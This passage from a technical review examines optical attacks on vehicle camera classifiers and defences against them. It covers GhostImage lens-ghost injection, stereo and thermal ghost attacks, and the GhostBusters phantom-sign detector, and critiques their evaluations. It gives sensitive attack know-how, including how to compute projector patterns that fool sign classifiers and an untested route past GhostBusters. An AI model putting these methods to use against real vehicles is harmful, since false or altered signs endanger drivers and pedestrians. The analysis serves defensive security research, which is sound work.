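| 3 | 9 × 9 | 8 × 8 |
| 4 | 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 2 × 2 |

At 5 metres, the formula allows about 26 pixels, but the test used four. The tests at 4 and 5 metres may therefore underestimate what the equipment could do. However, blur reduces the number of usable pixels below the formula's result, which includes every pixel that reaches the lens, even if it does not remain distinct on the sensor.

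Even by the formula's more generous estimate, the ghost shrinks to a single pixel at about 26 metres, and beyond that the projector could add only a patch of one colour. Man and colleagues suggest narrower beams for longer ranges, and say coloured lasers can imitate simple objects from farther away.

### How the camera changes the pattern

Projected colours change before they appear in the camera's image. Man and colleagues built a channel model, a set of equations that predicts the recorded image from the pixels sent to the projector. The model accounts for the projector's brightness, the camera's automatic exposure and the shift in colour.

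Automatic exposure keeps a picture from becoming too bright or too dark by changing the aperture or the exposure time. When the projector adds light, the camera compensates and the whole scene gets darker. If ambient light supplies I_env lux and the projector sends I lux to the camera, the model multiplies the brightness of the scene by

γ = I_env / (I + I_env)

The paper lists 300 lux of ambient light in the laboratory and 400 lux from the projector at 1 metre, so γ is 300/700, or 0.43. A white part of a sign that the camera would normally record at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops to 0.34.

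The complete model for one pixel is

y = γ × (ρ × I × H × δ/‖δ‖ + x)

where y is the recorded colour, x is the colour without the attack and δ is the colour sent to the projector. The constant ρ sets the strength of the ghost, and H is a matrix that corrects the colour.

Since γ multiplies both terms, automatic exposure darkens the ghost and the sign without changing the ratio between them. Extra light from the projector still makes the ghost brighter relative to the sign, because it adds only to the ghost. Raising the projector's light from 400 to 900 lux reduces γ to 0.25, so the white area darkens from 0.34 to 0.20 while the ghost becomes about 31% brighter. With a fixed exposure, the white area would stay at 0.8, leaving little room for a visible pattern before the pixels reached their maximum.

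Man and colleagues found H by projecting 100 random colours against a dark background and fitting the matrix that best converted them into the recorded colours. Under this matrix, a white projector pixel comes out as 0.6 red, 0.5 green and 0.8 blue, so the ghosts have a blue tint. In an example image, the model's prediction was much closer to the photographed ghost than the original picture was, although the model doesn't account for the blur in the photograph.

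### Plain pictures of signs

In the first set of tests, the attacker owns a camera like the target's but knows nothing about the software that classifies its images. Man and colleagues call this attacker camera-aware. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a traffic sign, reduces it to the resolution of the ghost and projects it.

The researchers trained their own classifier on about 510 images of eight American signs, including stop, yield, merge and pedestrian crossing. It reached 96% accuracy on roughly 130 images kept for testing. For creation attacks they projected signs against a blackboard, and for alteration attacks they placed a printed sign behind the ghost. They then cropped the photograph to the ghost and gave the cropped image to the classifier. An attempt succeeded if the classifier reported the intended sign. For comparison, they also added the reduced pictures directly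 to image files, without a projector or camera.

| Distance (m) | Creation, projected | Alteration, projected | Creation, image file | Alteration, image file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 34% | 34% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 15% | 10% | 36% | 28% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 14% | 13% |

At 1 metre, the colour shift, noise and blur between the projector and the image file cause the drop from 98% to 41%. Resolution isn't a factor, because both tests used the same reduced pictures. The steep fall beyond 3 metres appears in both creation columns, so lost detail explains much of it.

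The lowest creation rates are no better than chance. The classifier had to choose one of eight signs and could not answer "no sign". If each sign was the target equally often, a classifier that ignored the ghost and always gave the same answer would match the intended sign in 12.5% of tests. The 10% rate at 5 metres is therefore no evidence that the attack works at that distance. For alteration attacks, the baseline is close to zero, because a classifier that ignored the ghost would report the printed sign.

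### Patterns computed for one classifier

A stronger attacker, which Man and colleagues call system-aware, also knows the classifier's structure and internal weights, and can compute an adversarial perturbation instead of shrinking a picture. This perturbation is like the light patterns that Lovisotto and colleagues projected onto stop signs, but it reaches the camera through a ghost.

The computation looks for a pattern Δ that minimises

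R(Δ) + c × L(y, t)

Here R measures the amount of light, t is the intended sign and c sets the balance between using little light and fooling the classifier reliably. The channel model supplies y, the image that the camera should record with the pattern present. The loss L compares the classifier's scores:

L = max(−κ, highest score of any other sign − score of t)

Suppose an attacker wants a stop sign to read as a yield sign, and the classifier's scores are 6 for stop and 4 for yield. The loss is the difference, 2. The program adjusts the pattern until the yield score exceeds the stop score by κ. A larger κ gives the pattern more margin against errors in the model. Because the recorded pixels vary randomly, the program averages the scores over many simulated noisy images.

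Because a projector can only add light, the program must not produce negative values. In the first version of the paper, R penalises negative values much more heavily than positive ones. With the paper's settings, and the curve centred on zero as intended, the penalty for −0.5 is about nine times the penalty for +0.5. The conference version by Man and colleagues instead uses softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is positive for every x.

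The projector can only add light, which limits how an attacker can alter a real sign. The white letters on a stop sign are already bright in all three colours, and the projector cannot darken them individually. It can only brighten the area around them, while automatic exposure dims the whole picture.

The computed patterns worked much better than the plain pictures. In simulation, creation attacks succeeded every time, even with 2 × 2 grids. With the real projector and main camera, their success rate was 100% at 1 metre and fell only slightly with distance. Alteration was harder, especially from 3 metres, because the classifier's input still included the real sign behind the ghost and the two did not line up perfectly. Simulated alteration attacks with 8 × 8 grids succeeded 75% of the time overall.

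At the higher resolutions, some of the patterns resemble the signs they imitate. The one for an added lane, for example, contains two vertical bars. At 2 × 2, a pattern is four coloured squares, which no person would take for a sign. Each square's colour is set by three numbers, and those twelve numbers were enough to control a classifier with only eight possible answers.

Fooling a classifier with more possible answers into giving a chosen one takes a finer pattern. Man and colleagues simulated attacks on Inception V3, a standard image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 types of object. Patterns of 15 × 15 blocks or more produced the intended answer almost every time, but success fell sharply at 10 × 10 and below. Producing any wrong answer was much easier. A single block of colour did so 50% of the time, a 2 × 2 pattern 80% of the time, and patterns of 3 × 3 or more every time.

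The group also tried two other cameras. One had a smaller aperture, a simpler lens and automatic exposure that was not working. The group did not refit the channel model for this camera, and creation attacks succeeded in 75% of attempts at 1 metre, 46% at 2 metres, 34% at 3 metres and 12.5% at 4 metres, the last again matching the rate expected from guessing among eight signs. The other was an indoor security camera facing pictures on a monitor. All 60 combinations of six pictures and ten 3 × 3 patterns made Inception V3 misclassify the picture, for example by labelling a pair of sunglasses as a microwave. This was the easiest test because any wrong answer counted as a success.

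### Outdoor tests near a stop sign

For the outdoor tests, the researchers put their main camera on the bonnet of a parked car near a junction with a real stop sign. They placed the projector on the right-hand kerb, about 4 metres from the camera, and used computed patterns to try to change the stop sign into other signs.

| Time | Ambient light (lux) | Overall success | Stop to yield, added lane or pedestrian crossing |
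|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 | 51% | 100% |
| Night, headlights on | 30 | 42.9% | 100% |

The overall rates were about 30 percentage points lower than in the laboratory at the same distance. Man and colleagues attribute the difference to less predictable conditions and to reusing the laboratory channel model without refitting it.

The attack did slightly worse at night than at dusk, which is surprising because there was over 100 times as much ambient light at dusk. The explanation may be that some sign changes always worked at night and others never did. A stop sign can turn into seven other signs in this classifier, and the night success rate of 42.9% is three-sevenths, as it would be if the three listed changes always worked and the other four never did. At dusk, the other four apparently worked occasionally. If so, the night figure mainly reflects which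 signs the classifier confuses with a stop sign, and the difference between dusk and night could come from a few attempts.

The dusk result is harder to explain. Man and colleagues estimate from their laboratory measurements that reliable success requires about 4/3 as much light from the projector as from the surroundings. At noon that would be about 53,000 lux at the lens, which fits the complete failure. At dusk it would be about 5,300 lux. The paper lists the projector's maximum as 1,200 lux at 1 metre, which falls to 75 lux at 4 metres. According to the model, such a beam would darken the scene by only 2%.

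Either the beam was much brighter outdoors than those values imply, or a very faint pattern was enough to change this classifier's output. The description of the light is also odd, because 4,000 lux is ten times the figure Lovisotto and colleagues give for sunset under a clear sky. That is closer to an overcast afternoon, so the attack may not be limited to darkness.

Man and colleagues argue that a stronger projector with a narrower beam could overcome sunlight. They calculate that one rated at 9,000 lumens would be enough at 1 metre, but they did not test this.

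### Keeping the ghost on a moving target

None of these tests used a moving car. Movement changes the ghost's position and the pattern inside it, and either change can spoil an alteration attack, which requires the ghost and the sign to overlap almost completely.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 60 cm wide, 12 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right appears 50 pixels wide and 250 pixels to the right of the centre. A ghost with r = 2 covers the sign only if the projector appears 500 pixels to the left of the centre, as it does when it is, for instance, 4 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. If the car moves forward by half a metre, which takes about a ninth of a second at 10 mph, the sign shifts to 261 pixels from the centre and the ghost to 286. The ghost is then off by about half the width of the sign.

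The pattern is even more sensitive to movement, because only the projector pixels that fall on a patch 1.25 mm wide reach the ghost. If the car sways sideways by 1.25 mm, a completely different set of pixels lands there. The beam is only 20 cm wide at 4 metres. An attacker would have to follow the lens to within a fraction of a millimetre, or fill the beam with repeated copies of the pattern and accept that the ghost will often show parts of two copies. Man and colleagues acknowledge that without accurate tracking, an attacker can inject ghosts only sporadically. They cite earlier systems that locate and dazzle cameras, but dazzling a camera takes far less precision than injecting a pattern into it.

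The short range also leaves little time for the attack. A car travelling at 10 mph goes from 5 metres to 1 metre from a roadside projector in 0.9 seconds. A tracker with the research simulator's settings would have recorded the real sign from farther away and would still have that record after the car had passed the projector. Creating a false sign is more feasible, since that tracker needs only four frames to register one.

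Man and colleagues also suggest mounting the projector on a drone or in a vehicle ahead of the target. A projector travelling with the target could stay within range much longer, although the vibration of both vehicles would still shift the pattern. A car waiting at a junction would be the easiest target, but a false sign could only delay its departure.

A display attached to the camera avoids the problem of aiming. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) presents EvilEye, which uses a transparent display between the camera and the scene to add computed patterns to the picture. The attacker can change the pattern for different objects, and the attack was less affected by changes in ambient light than earlier physical attacks were. However, someone has to get access to the car, install the display and leave it there unnoticed.

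The researchers' classifier also differs greatly from the software in a car. They cropped out the ghost themselves, whereas in a car an object detector would first have to find it and put a box around it. They suggest that an attacker could design patterns to attract the detector as well, but the main experiments did not test this, and they included no tracker, planner or production driver-assistance system. Computing the patterns also requires the classifier's weights, which manufacturers do not normally publish. Patterns often transfer from one network to another, which Man and colleagues mention as a way around this, but the blocks in a distant ghost leave little room to design a pattern that works on several networks.

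### Coated lenses, stereo cameras and thermal cameras

Most modern camera lenses have coatings that reduce reflections. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *DoubleStar* that these coatings made GhostImage harder to carry out. A strong white light still produced a green ghost directly opposite the source, with a distance ratio of 1, so the source had to be in the picture.

Their own attack uses these green spots against stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the distance is

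z = f × b / s

where f is the focal length, b the gap between the lenses and s the difference in position. With one light aimed at each lens, a green spot appears in each image. If the software takes the two spots for a single object, it calculates a distance for something that is not there. For lights a distance D apart and z metres away, with D greater than b, the false object appears at

z_false = z × b / (D − b)

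With lenses 12 cm apart and lights 1 metre apart and 4 metres away, the false object appears about 55 cm from the camera. Because a stereo camera measures a false depth for these spots, checking depth may not expose them as it might a flat image.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on two stereo cameras and a commercial drone. They combined the green ghosts with direct glare from the lights, and the drone detected false obstacles from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres during the day. In daylight, the glare usually caused the false detections, and the ghosts usually failed to. The researchers think this happened because automatic exposure darkened the picture in response to the glare, making the ghosts hard to detect. In *GhostImage*, the same mechanism helped the attacker. The two findings are compatible if coatings make the ghosts much weaker, because a weak ghost can disappear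 when the picture darkens, while a strong one stays visible.

Software can also suppress ghosts. Zhou and colleagues gave their attack images to three neural networks that estimate depth, and the green spots were absent from the output of one, AANet.

Thermal cameras, which some developers of automated vehicles use to detect people at night, have the same weakness. In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues placed a heat source cut to the shape of a person in front of a thermal camera. A ghost of the same shape appeared directly opposite the source, again with a ratio of 1. In ordinary cameras, a lamp's ghost takes the shape of the aperture, but a projector can produce other shapes by varying the light across the lens, as the signs in *GhostImage* show. Those signs are an exception to the statement in *The Heat is On* that ghosts in ordinary cameras cannot keep the shape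 of their source.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, Bhupathiraju and colleagues created false obstacles with a success rate of up to 91%. Some of these obstacles persisted for minutes after the attack, which suggests a separate fault in the camera's calibration, so the figure does not measure how well ghost reflections alone work during driving.

### Lens hoods, flare detection and the later detector

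A lens hood, a rim around the front of the lens, is the simplest countermeasure. It blocks light from outside the camera's view, so it would stop an attacker who hides the projector there. It cannot block a projector within the view without also blocking part of the road. Man and colleagues say that hoods narrow the angle of view too much for many vehicles. They also mention liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape and have fewer reflecting surfaces but were not in wide use.

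Making the classifier more robust is difficult. Most defences against adversarial perturbations are designed for small changes to an image, because a person would notice larger ones. Nobody looks at the camera's image while the car is driving, so a ghost can be as bright as the projector allows. In simulation, Man and colleagues attacked a network trained with defensive distillation, a method intended to resist such perturbations. The attack succeeded more often than it had against the undefended sign classifier. The defence was therefore not enough, but the comparison does not show that it made the network more vulnerable, because the two networks recognised different types of object.

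Other proposals compare the detection with information from outside the image. A car could look up the locations of real signs on a map, consult other sensors or check whether an object has appeared suddenly. A map would be the most direct of these checks against a false stop sign, but it cannot confirm that a pedestrian is real.

Ghosts are hard to detect directly because they are faint and transparent, and because sunlight and street lamps often produce harmless ones. An attacker might also design a ghost to evade the detector, just as the computed patterns fool the classifier.

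In 2024, Man, Li and Gerdes published an extended journal version, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*, with a detector for ghosts. The detector checks only whether a ghost overlaps an object that the camera system has detected, not whether the ghost is malicious, so harmless ghosts elsewhere in the picture do not matter. It then uses consistency across space and time to remove false alarms.

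On the study's experimental data, the detector's equal error rate was 5% in the worst case. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it missed 5% of attacks and wrongly rejected 5% of genuine detections.

If that false-positive rate applied to every sign, a car passing 300 a day would ignore 15 real ones. The actual number would probably be lower, since many signs appear without a light strong enough to cause a ghost. A manufacturer could also choose a stricter threshold and accept more missed attacks, but the equal error rate does not show how many more. The hardest case is a low sun that puts a natural ghost over a real stop sign. Both the sign and the overlap are then real, so the detector has to rely on how the sign and the ghost move from frame to frame.

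## GhostBusters, a detector that checks context, surface, light and depth

GhostBusters, the Ben-Gurion group's defence, checks whether each road sign that a car's object detector finds is real or a phantom. It is meant for pictures out on the road, such as a stop sign projected onto a wall, not for reflections inside the lens. It uses only camera images because the group concluded from its Tesla tests that a car acts on its camera even when its other sensors find nothing.

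In January 2020, the group described a first version that examined a sign's context, surface and reflected light and detected phantoms with an AUC of 0.99 (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2020). By the conference that November, the group had added a check of depth.

### Seven candidate cues

The group visually compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and listed seven differences: size, angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses only the last four. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the patent application for the detector, also explains the other three. A phantom may be larger or smaller than a regulation sign. Its skew may not match its position in the picture, because the projector stood at an angle or the wall does not face the camera. Parts of it may be blurred where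 an uneven surface lies outside the projector's focal range.

A single camera cannot easily separate size from distance, so the application suggests two cameras facing the same way. The group does not explain why it left out angle and focus, but an attacker can avoid errors in both by projecting squarely onto a smooth wall.

The patent application covers traffic lights, obstacles, vehicles and pedestrians as well as signs. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Ben Nassi* lists it as US patent 12,190,242, granted on 7 January 2025 to B. G. Negev Technologies and Applications, a company at Ben-Gurion University. The group tested the detector only on signs, so the grant is not evidence that it works on pedestrians.

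### One sign through the four networks

For example, an attacker might project a stop sign 60 cm across onto a brick wall 20 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres to the right. If the camera records frames of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign is 30 pixels wide in the image. After the object detector draws a box around the sign, GhostBusters makes four pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, each for a separate neural network. The sizes below come from the example in the patent application.

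The context picture shows the sign's surroundings. The software crops a ninth of the frame around the sign, for instance 640 × 360 pixels, shrinks the crop and blanks out a 45 × 45 pixel square in the middle. This hides the sign, so the network classifies the place from the surroundings alone. A post below the blank square suggests a real sign, and bare wall on all sides suggests a phantom. At 20 metres, the blank covers an area about 4.5 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, so it also hides roughly the top metre of any post.

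For the surface picture, the software crops the frame closely around the sign and keeps the full colour. Bricks, leaves or bark showing through the sign would reveal a projection. But the software has to enlarge a 30 × 30 pixel crop to 128 × 128, which adds no detail. A course of bricks 7.5 cm high is fewer than four pixels high in the original crop. At the simulator's deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 50 mph needs about 74 metres to stop. At that distance the sign is 8 pixels wide and a course of bricks is one pixel high. The surface cue is therefore likely to be weakest when the software has to decide early because the car is moving fast. The group does not report results by distance.

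The light picture uses the same close crop but replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with the largest of the three. A red pixel of (200, 30, 30) and a white one of (200, 200, 200) both become 200. This removes colour but keeps the pattern of brightness. The researchers expect this pattern to differ between real and projected signs because the paint on a real sign reflects light, while a projected sign usually sends more light to the camera.

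Depth comes from optical flow, the movement of each part of the picture between two consecutive frames. If the car moves forward by s metres between frames, a point Z metres away that appears x pixels from the spot the car is heading towards moves outward by about

u = x × s / Z

pixels. At 10 metres per second and 30 frames a second, s is 0.33 metres. The projected sign is 150 pixels to the right of the centre, so it moves 2.5 pixels, and the bricks around it move almost exactly as far. A real sign on a post in the same position would also move 2.5 pixels, but a building 60 metres away behind it would move only 0.8. The real sign therefore stands out from its background in the flow picture, and the projection does not. The software calculates the flow with a standard method published by Gunnar Farnebäck in 2003 and turns it into a colour picture, with hue for the direction of movement and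 brightness for the speed.

All four networks have the same layout. Three layers of filters extract features at decreasing resolution, and three more layers reduce these to 16 numbers, then four, then two. The last two are the network's scores for "real" and "phantom".

A fifth network, the combiner, takes four numbers from the layer before each network's score, 16 in all, and does not use the scores themselves. The group prefers these inner values because they describe the picture in more detail than a yes or no. For example, two networks might both classify a sign as real while their inner values differ in a way that the combiner has learned to associate with phantoms. The combiner's result goes to the software that plans the car's actions, which can then disregard a sign classified as a phantom. A manufacturer could run the check on every object or only on urgent ones, such as a person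 in the car's path.

### Why the group chose a committee

Engineers call this arrangement a committee of experts. The group argues that a single network would rely on whichever property most easily separates the training images, which is probably brightness for signs projected at night. It could then fail to detect a phantom of ordinary brightness, and an attacker would have only one property to imitate. Separate networks prevent this because the context network never receives the sign itself and the depth network never receives its colour.

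To test the argument, the group trained a single network on the same task. With the threshold set so that neither system rejected a real sign in the test set, the committee caught 99.4% of phantoms and the single network caught 97.6%. The patent application gives the single network's rate as 90.6%, with no explanation for the difference. The committee missed a quarter as many phantoms as the single network by the first figure, and about a sixteenth as many by the patent application's figure.

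This comparison favours the committee because, in the application, the single network receives only a crop of the detected sign, while the committee also has the surroundings and the previous frame. Some or all of the committee's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from its structure. A comparison with a single network that takes all four pictures as input would have been fairer.

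The group also counts disagreement among the networks as a strength. At least one network disagreed with the others on 90% of the images, a higher share than in any smaller committee. But adding a network cannot reduce the number of images on which at least one disagrees, so the largest committee was bound to have the highest figure.

Each sign is either real or a phantom, so whenever the networks disagree, at least one is wrong. Because they disagree in 90% of cases, their four error rates must add up to at least 90%, an average of at least 22.5% per network. In one example from the application, the context network misclassified a real sign because of its surroundings, but the light network classified it correctly from its brightness, and the combiner's final answer was correct. Most of the committee's accuracy therefore depends on the combiner having learned, from one set of recordings,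 which network to follow in which situation.

### The recordings

All the images came from a dashcam. The group filmed real signs while driving around city streets at night, then projected 40 types of traffic sign onto nine surfaces and drove past them to film the phantoms. An existing sign detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, found and cropped the signs in both sets of video.

This produced 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The context network had a separate set of 20,658 images. It was trained to distinguish views with a sign in the middle from random views of the road without one, with the centre blanked out in both cases. It therefore learned where signs usually stand, and its training did not require images of phantoms.

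The real signs all came from night driving, so the results don't show how many real signs GhostBusters would reject by day. The phantoms were all projections of signs. The tests did not include television screens, digital billboards, printed signs or pedestrians, although a stop sign in a television advertisement had stopped the group's Tesla and a projected pedestrian had slowed one. The detector would depend more on context and depth for screens, which are smooth and have no bricks or leaves to show through, and for printed signs, which reflect light much as real ones do.

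Electronic speed-limit signs pose the opposite problem because they are real but emit light. A light network trained on painted signs and projections could easily mistake a glowing sign for a phantom. The defence could then cause a car to ignore a variable speed limit on a motorway and drive too fast.

How the group divided the images between training and testing also matters. A dashcam records a passing sign in many consecutive frames that look almost the same. If frames of the same sign end up in both sets, a network can do well on the test by recognising a sign from its training images.

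This seems to have happened. The two sets contain 25,540 images in total, and the training set's 20,432 images are exactly 80% of them. Splitting the images individually would give that exact share, but splitting them by whole drives or whole signs rarely would. If the group did assign images at random and a sign appeared in ten frames, the chance that a given test image of it had none of its nine near-duplicates in the training set would be 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

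According to the patent application, the test set also contained phantoms on surfaces absent from the training set, which is somewhat reassuring, but the application gives no separate result for them. With only nine surfaces, few can have been new, and a score of 99.4% over all the test images could hide a much lower score on new surfaces.

Location could also have helped the networks tell phantoms from real signs. The phantoms were filmed in one part of the city and the real signs on drives around the city, so the networks could have separated the two groups by street lighting or buildings instead of by the effects of projection. Filming real signs in the phantom area would have controlled for this.

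The group advises others who want to repeat the data collection to mount the projector on the car's roof with the dashcam, because the phantom then stays at a fixed place in the frame and is easier to label. A phantom from a roadside projector grows and moves outward in the frame as the car approaches, as a real sign does. If the group recorded its own phantoms from the roof, the depth network may have learned to detect projections that travel with the car, another possible giveaway that an attacker's roadside projection would lack.

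### What each network contributes

The group tested every combination of the networks to find out which ones mattered. The table uses results from the patent application and gives the share of phantoms each combination caught when the threshold allowed no false rejections in the test set.

| Other networks in use | Without depth | With depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.0% |
| Context | 4.9% | 72.5% |
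| Surface | 79.6% | 99.0% |
| Light | 1.7% or 17% | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Context and light | 22.1% | 98.7% |
| Surface and light | 0% | 99.3% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The application prints the result for light alone as "0.0.17", which could mean either figure in the table.

Adding depth improved every combination, usually by a lot. The group concludes that all four networks contribute and that performance generally improves as networks are added, with a few exceptions. Those exceptions are large, however. Adding light to surface reduced the share of phantoms detected from 79.6% to zero, and adding it to context and surface reduced the share from 98.6% to 66.7%.

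Such results can arise because a threshold that rejects no real signs depends entirely on the one real sign that looks most like a phantom. Suppose 1,000 phantoms score between 0.90 and 0.99, and 999 of 1,000 real signs score below 0.1, but the last real sign, perhaps one in the glare of a street lamp, scores 0.995. The threshold has to be above 0.995, so the detector catches no phantoms, even though its AUC is 0.999. A single image like this may explain the zero for surface and light, and the high scores are unstable for the same reason.

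Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Removing the context network lowers the rate from 99.4% to 99.3%. That would be a difference of about five images if all 5,108 test images were phantoms, and the actual difference was smaller because many were real signs. The results are good evidence for combining depth with surface or light, but they barely support including context. Context might still help with signs in advertisements, which the test set did not include.

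The early version, which used context, surface and light, had an AUC of 0.99. In the later tests shown in the table, the same three cues missed a third of phantoms when the group allowed no false rejections. The data may have changed in the meantime, but a detector can clearly have an AUC of 0.99 and still miss too many phantoms for a manufacturer to want to use it.

### How many attacks still get through

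The group also ran GhostBusters on the output of seven existing sign detectors. On their own, these detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms, which shows that the weakness is common to many detectors and not specific to Mobileye's or Tesla's software.

The group gives two figures for the share of attacks that still succeed with GhostBusters in place, 0.01% and an average of less than 1%. These differ by a factor of up to 100.

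The rest of the results favour the higher figure. An attack succeeds if the sign detector accepts the phantom and GhostBusters then misses it. At the threshold with no false rejections, GhostBusters misses 0.6%. If it misses about the same share of the phantoms that each detector accepts, the remaining success rate is between

0.812 × 0.006 = 0.49%

and

0.997 × 0.006 = 0.60%

which is under 1% but about 50 times as high as 0.01%.

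The test set is also too small to measure a rate of 0.01% for any one detector, since a single miss among 5,108 images is 0.02%. The most likely explanation is a misplaced percent sign, because 0.55% written as a proportion is 0.0055, which rounds to 0.01. The two figures may instead belong to different thresholds, as the group tested each detector both at the usual 0.5 and at a threshold tuned to avoid false rejections. A threshold of 0.5 could let through fewer phantoms, but it would probably also reject some real signs. About half a per cent is therefore the better estimate for a car that must not ignore real signs.

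### What zero false rejections can establish

The group reports its results at a false-positive rate of zero, but the patent application shows that it chose the threshold on the test set. The zero rate is therefore a condition the group set rather than a finding. Any detector can meet that condition by accepting more phantoms as real, and the combination of surface and light met it by accepting all of them.

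The test still limits how high the true rate can be. Suppose the threshold sits at the highest score among n independent real signs. The chance that more than a fraction p of all real signs would exceed it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

as the upper limit with 95% confidence. If all 5,108 test images had shown different real signs, the limit would be 0.06%. A car that passes 300 signs a day might then ignore a real one about every six days.

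The true limit is higher, because some of the images showed phantoms and many of the others were repeat images of the same signs. If half the images showed real signs and each sign appeared in ten of them, the test covered only about 255 signs. The limit would then be 1.2%, or between three and four ignored signs a day. The group does not report the actual figures for either assumption.

A car that passes 300 signs a day passes 109,500 a year. Showing that it would ignore fewer than one real sign a year would require a test on about 330,000 independent real signs with no false rejections. A manufacturer that collects video from its customers' cars could gather that many, but a university group with one dashcam could not.

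A car could reduce these errors by rejecting a sign only after GhostBusters had classified it as a phantom in several frames. This would work well if the errors were random, but it would help little with a real sign that looks like a phantom in every frame, such as one fixed flat against a brick wall.

### Depth when the car is slow or stationary

The cue that helped most in the tests works only when the car is moving. In the flow formula, s is zero for a stationary car, so neither real signs nor projections produce any flow. A phantom could still keep a stationary car waiting at a junction.

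The depth network would still receive a picture when the car is stationary. According to the patent application, the software scales the brightness of the flow picture between the smallest and largest movements in it. If it does this separately for each picture, random camera noise in a stationary car would fill the whole range from dark to bright and look like strong movement. The 66.7% result for the other three networks is a rough guide to how the detector could perform without depth. The actual result could be worse, because that test used a combiner trained without depth, while the full system would still receive the meaningless depth input.

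Slow traffic weakens the cue too. At 2 metres per second, the sign in the earlier example moves 0.5 pixels between frames and the building behind it moves 0.17. The cue is also weak near the point the car is heading towards, because the flow is proportional to the distance from that point in the image. A sign 20 metres ahead and 30 cm to one side of the car's path appears 15 pixels from that point and moves a quarter of a pixel between frames at 10 metres per second. The television that stopped the Tesla stood in the middle of the road, where this problem is greatest.

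Comparing frames taken farther apart in time would show more movement. In half a second at 2 metres per second, the car covers a metre and the sign moves about 8 pixels. But a split-second phantom might have disappeared by then.

A brief phantom also complicates the optical flow in the frame where it first appears. Farnebäck's method looks for the previous position of each part of the picture, and a sign that has just appeared has none. The resulting disordered flow could help to expose the phantom if the network had seen similar cases in training. The group says that GhostBusters protects against split-second attacks but mentions no flashing signs in the recordings.

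The group expects depth to be most useful for pictures of solid objects. A projected pedestrian is flat, so all of it moves with the surface behind it, while parts of a real person at different distances move differently. Real road signs are also flat, so the group relies on the other networks for those. But depth considerably improved the detection of phantom signs in the ablation tests, which suggests that it is more useful than the group expects. The most plausible reason is the difference in depth between a real sign on a post and its distant background. A real sign on a wall would lack that difference, while a phantom on a billboard or tree trunk would have it around the edge of the billboard or trunk.

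### Eight computed attacks

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters might design a phantom to fool it as well as the sign detector. The group tested this with eight white-box attacks, for which the attacker knows the networks' internal weights. *Phantom of the ADAS* cites eight standard methods of this kind. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error:

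x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

where x is the original picture and L is the error. Another method repeats this in small steps. DeepFool, NewtonFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an elastic-net attack search in different ways for a small change that is enough to alter the result. The remaining two alter only the few pixels that matter most, or confine the change to a conspicuous patch.

On average, the committee was more accurate than any individual network under these attacks, by more than 50%. The group explains that an attacker has to overcome each cue separately. To make the surface look right, the attacker needs a smooth wall, but a sign on a smooth wall is in the wrong place and has no depth. Sunlight or headlights would also change its brightness.

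The attacks were almost certainly digital. *Phantom of the ADAS* cites the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that applies such attacks to image data, and doesn't describe projecting the altered signs. In one respect, this makes the test harder for GhostBusters than a real attack would be, because a program can edit any pixel of the light or depth picture, while a projector can only add light and has very little influence on how a wall moves through the camera's view.

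In another respect, the test may have been too easy. The group compares each network's accuracy alone with its accuracy as part of the committee, which suggests that each attack targeted one network while the other three received normal pictures. A committee should handle that well. An attacker with full knowledge would instead compute one pattern against the combiner and all four networks together, and the published results do not show how GhostBusters would perform against such an attack.

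An attacker might evade the detector without computing anything, by projecting a sign onto a blank panel on a roadside post. Such a panel is an exception to the group's assumption, made in defending the context cue, that smooth surfaces are rare where signs belong. The projected sign would have plausible surroundings, a smooth surface and the same movement against the background as a real sign. Only its light would be unusual, and the light network alone caught at most 17% of phantoms. The recordings covered nine surfaces, but the group does not report a test of this kind.

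Kim, Shin and Jo (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection Based on Improved GhostBusters*, added a fifth kind of information, the frequencies in the image, which describe how finely its brightness varies from place to place. The idea is reasonable because a blurred projection lacks the finest variation, and a projector's pixel grid or a computed perturbation can add fine variation that a real sign would not have. Kim and colleagues report that their version, F-GhostBusters, detects phantoms better than the original and helps against adversarial examples. The original missed only 0.6% of phantoms on the group's own test set, so a convincing improvement would have to be shown on harder material, such as new surfaces, daylight or screens.

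### Running time

GhostBusters is small enough to run alongside a car's other software. It has about one million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with about 144 million in VGG19, a widely used image network. On an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, it took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign, or about 838 signs a second, while using about 35% of the card's capacity.

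These times come from 100 batches of 500 signs each. At 1.2 milliseconds per sign, a batch takes 0.6 seconds, but a car has to check one or two signs immediately. Graphics cards work most efficiently on large batches, so a single sign could take longer than the batch average. The group also does not say whether the time includes calculating the optical flow, which has to happen before the depth network can start.

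The detector could run more slowly in a car than on the desktop card and still be fast enough. A system that processes 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for each frame. If the car's processor took ten times as long as the desktop card, it would need 12 milliseconds per sign and could check four signs in every frame, provided that nothing else was using the processor. With more signs in view, the system could check the nearest first, or only those that would make the car brake.

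## Checking a camera's detections against time, other sensors, maps and signed signs

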